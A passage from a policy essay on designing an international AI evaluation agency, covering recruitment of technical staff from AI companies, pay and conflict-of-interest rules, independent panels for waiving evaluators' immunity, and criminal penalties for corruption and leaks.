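Few people have the technical expertise an international AI agency would need. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building the most advanced models. An agency that hired 200 evaluators only from these companies would need 4 per cent of their researchers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites a report that the EU was struggling to hire for the safety unit of its AI Office, and notes that METR, an evaluation organization with a much narrower task, had 30 staff.

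Some researchers will accept a financial loss for their principles. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over safety concerns two months before his shares vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Others are willing to work for a government. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, was already being brought in to lead the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre when the department chose someone else. These two cases show that such people exist, but not that an agency could find 200 of them, and Coxon was protesting rather than applying to be an inspector.

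Pay is probably a bigger obstacle to recruitment than ethics rules. Someone who can leave a developer with $2 million in shares probably wants a P-4 post for reasons other than the salary. She might well accept a rule that freezes the value of her shares and a paid one-year wait after she leaves the agency, but a forced sale at a low price followed by a year without income would be much harder to accept. The agency can therefore set strict rules if it compensates staff for the money they lose, and it should reserve the strictest rules for people who sign findings.

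### Who should decide on a waiver

If the executive head no longer decided whether to waive immunity, governments might want to give that decision to the governing body. In the design by Scher and colleagues, that body would be the United States and China, acting by consensus. Either country could then block the prosecution of its own nationals, or the two could agree to waive the immunity of an evaluator who had annoyed them both.

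A small panel of independent judges would be safer. Its members could serve a single long term, so they would not need to please anyone to be reappointed. Judges from the country asking for the waiver could stand aside.

This could help states intimidate inspectors, depending on the test the panel applies. Suppose an evaluator reports that a government has hidden a large cluster of AI chips, and the government charges her with stealing trade secrets. Under the UN's present test, the executive head can refuse to waive her immunity because a trial would harm the organization's interests. If the agency had to waive immunity whenever there was credible evidence of a crime, the government could supply that evidence, since it controls the police and perhaps the witnesses.

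An independent panel that kept the present test would add much less risk. It could ask whether the charge came soon after an unwelcome report, and whether the prosecutor could prove it without asking the court to judge the report itself. A charge based on a bank transfer from a developer would usually raise fewer concerns on these points than one based on what an inspector had copied during an inspection. The panel could also limit the waiver to the courts of a country that had not been inspected. The dispute over the dates in Bahel's waiver shows that the panel would have to word such a limit precisely.

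The agency should let a panel of judges decide whether to waive immunity, instead of its executive head, without making waivers easier to get. This would probably lead to few extra convictions, because states rarely ask for waivers. The panel would matter most in a case against a senior official, where few people would trust a refusal by the executive head. The panel could also hold a power like the OPCW's to waive immunity for serious leaks.

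### Making serious breaches a crime

Waiving an evaluator's immunity cannot lead to a conviction if the conduct is legal in the country that receives the case. The treaty could oblige every member state to make it a crime for agency staff to sell confidential information or to take money, shares or a promised job in return for a finding. The treaty should also make it a crime to pay staff for either, and allow states to prosecute their own citizens for acts committed abroad.

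Scher and colleagues would require states to penalize researchers who carry out forbidden AI research, so their draft could easily add a similar duty to penalize corrupt evaluators. They state that IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks, but only national courts can impose those penalties, because the IAEA cannot imprison anyone. For example, the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which they also cite, provided for fines and imprisonment for the unauthorized disclosure of nuclear secrets.

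A secrecy law could also be used against an honest evaluator who revealed that her managers had suppressed a dangerous result. The draft by Scher and colleagues protects people who report serious risks in good faith, and it voids any contract that forbids such reports. But it lets them report to any member government as well as to the agency, so an evaluator could give a foreign company's secrets to her own government and call it a warning. A better rule would protect reports to an independent body inside the agency, and protect reports to governments only if that body failed to act within a short time.

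Governments may also pass the law and then not use it, just as they have left most of the UN's referrals unanswered. The treaty could require a state to reply within six months of a referral and explain any decision not to prosecute, and the agency could publish the replies. This would not force a prosecutor to act, but it would show whether the difficulty was missing evidence, a gap in the law or a lack of interest.

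Criminal law should not cover every broken rule. An evaluator who forgets to list a small shareholding should get a reminder or a reprimand, not prison. If she deliberately hides $2 million of shares in a company and then approves its model, the agency should dismiss her, and a prosecutor should investigate whether the company rewarded her.
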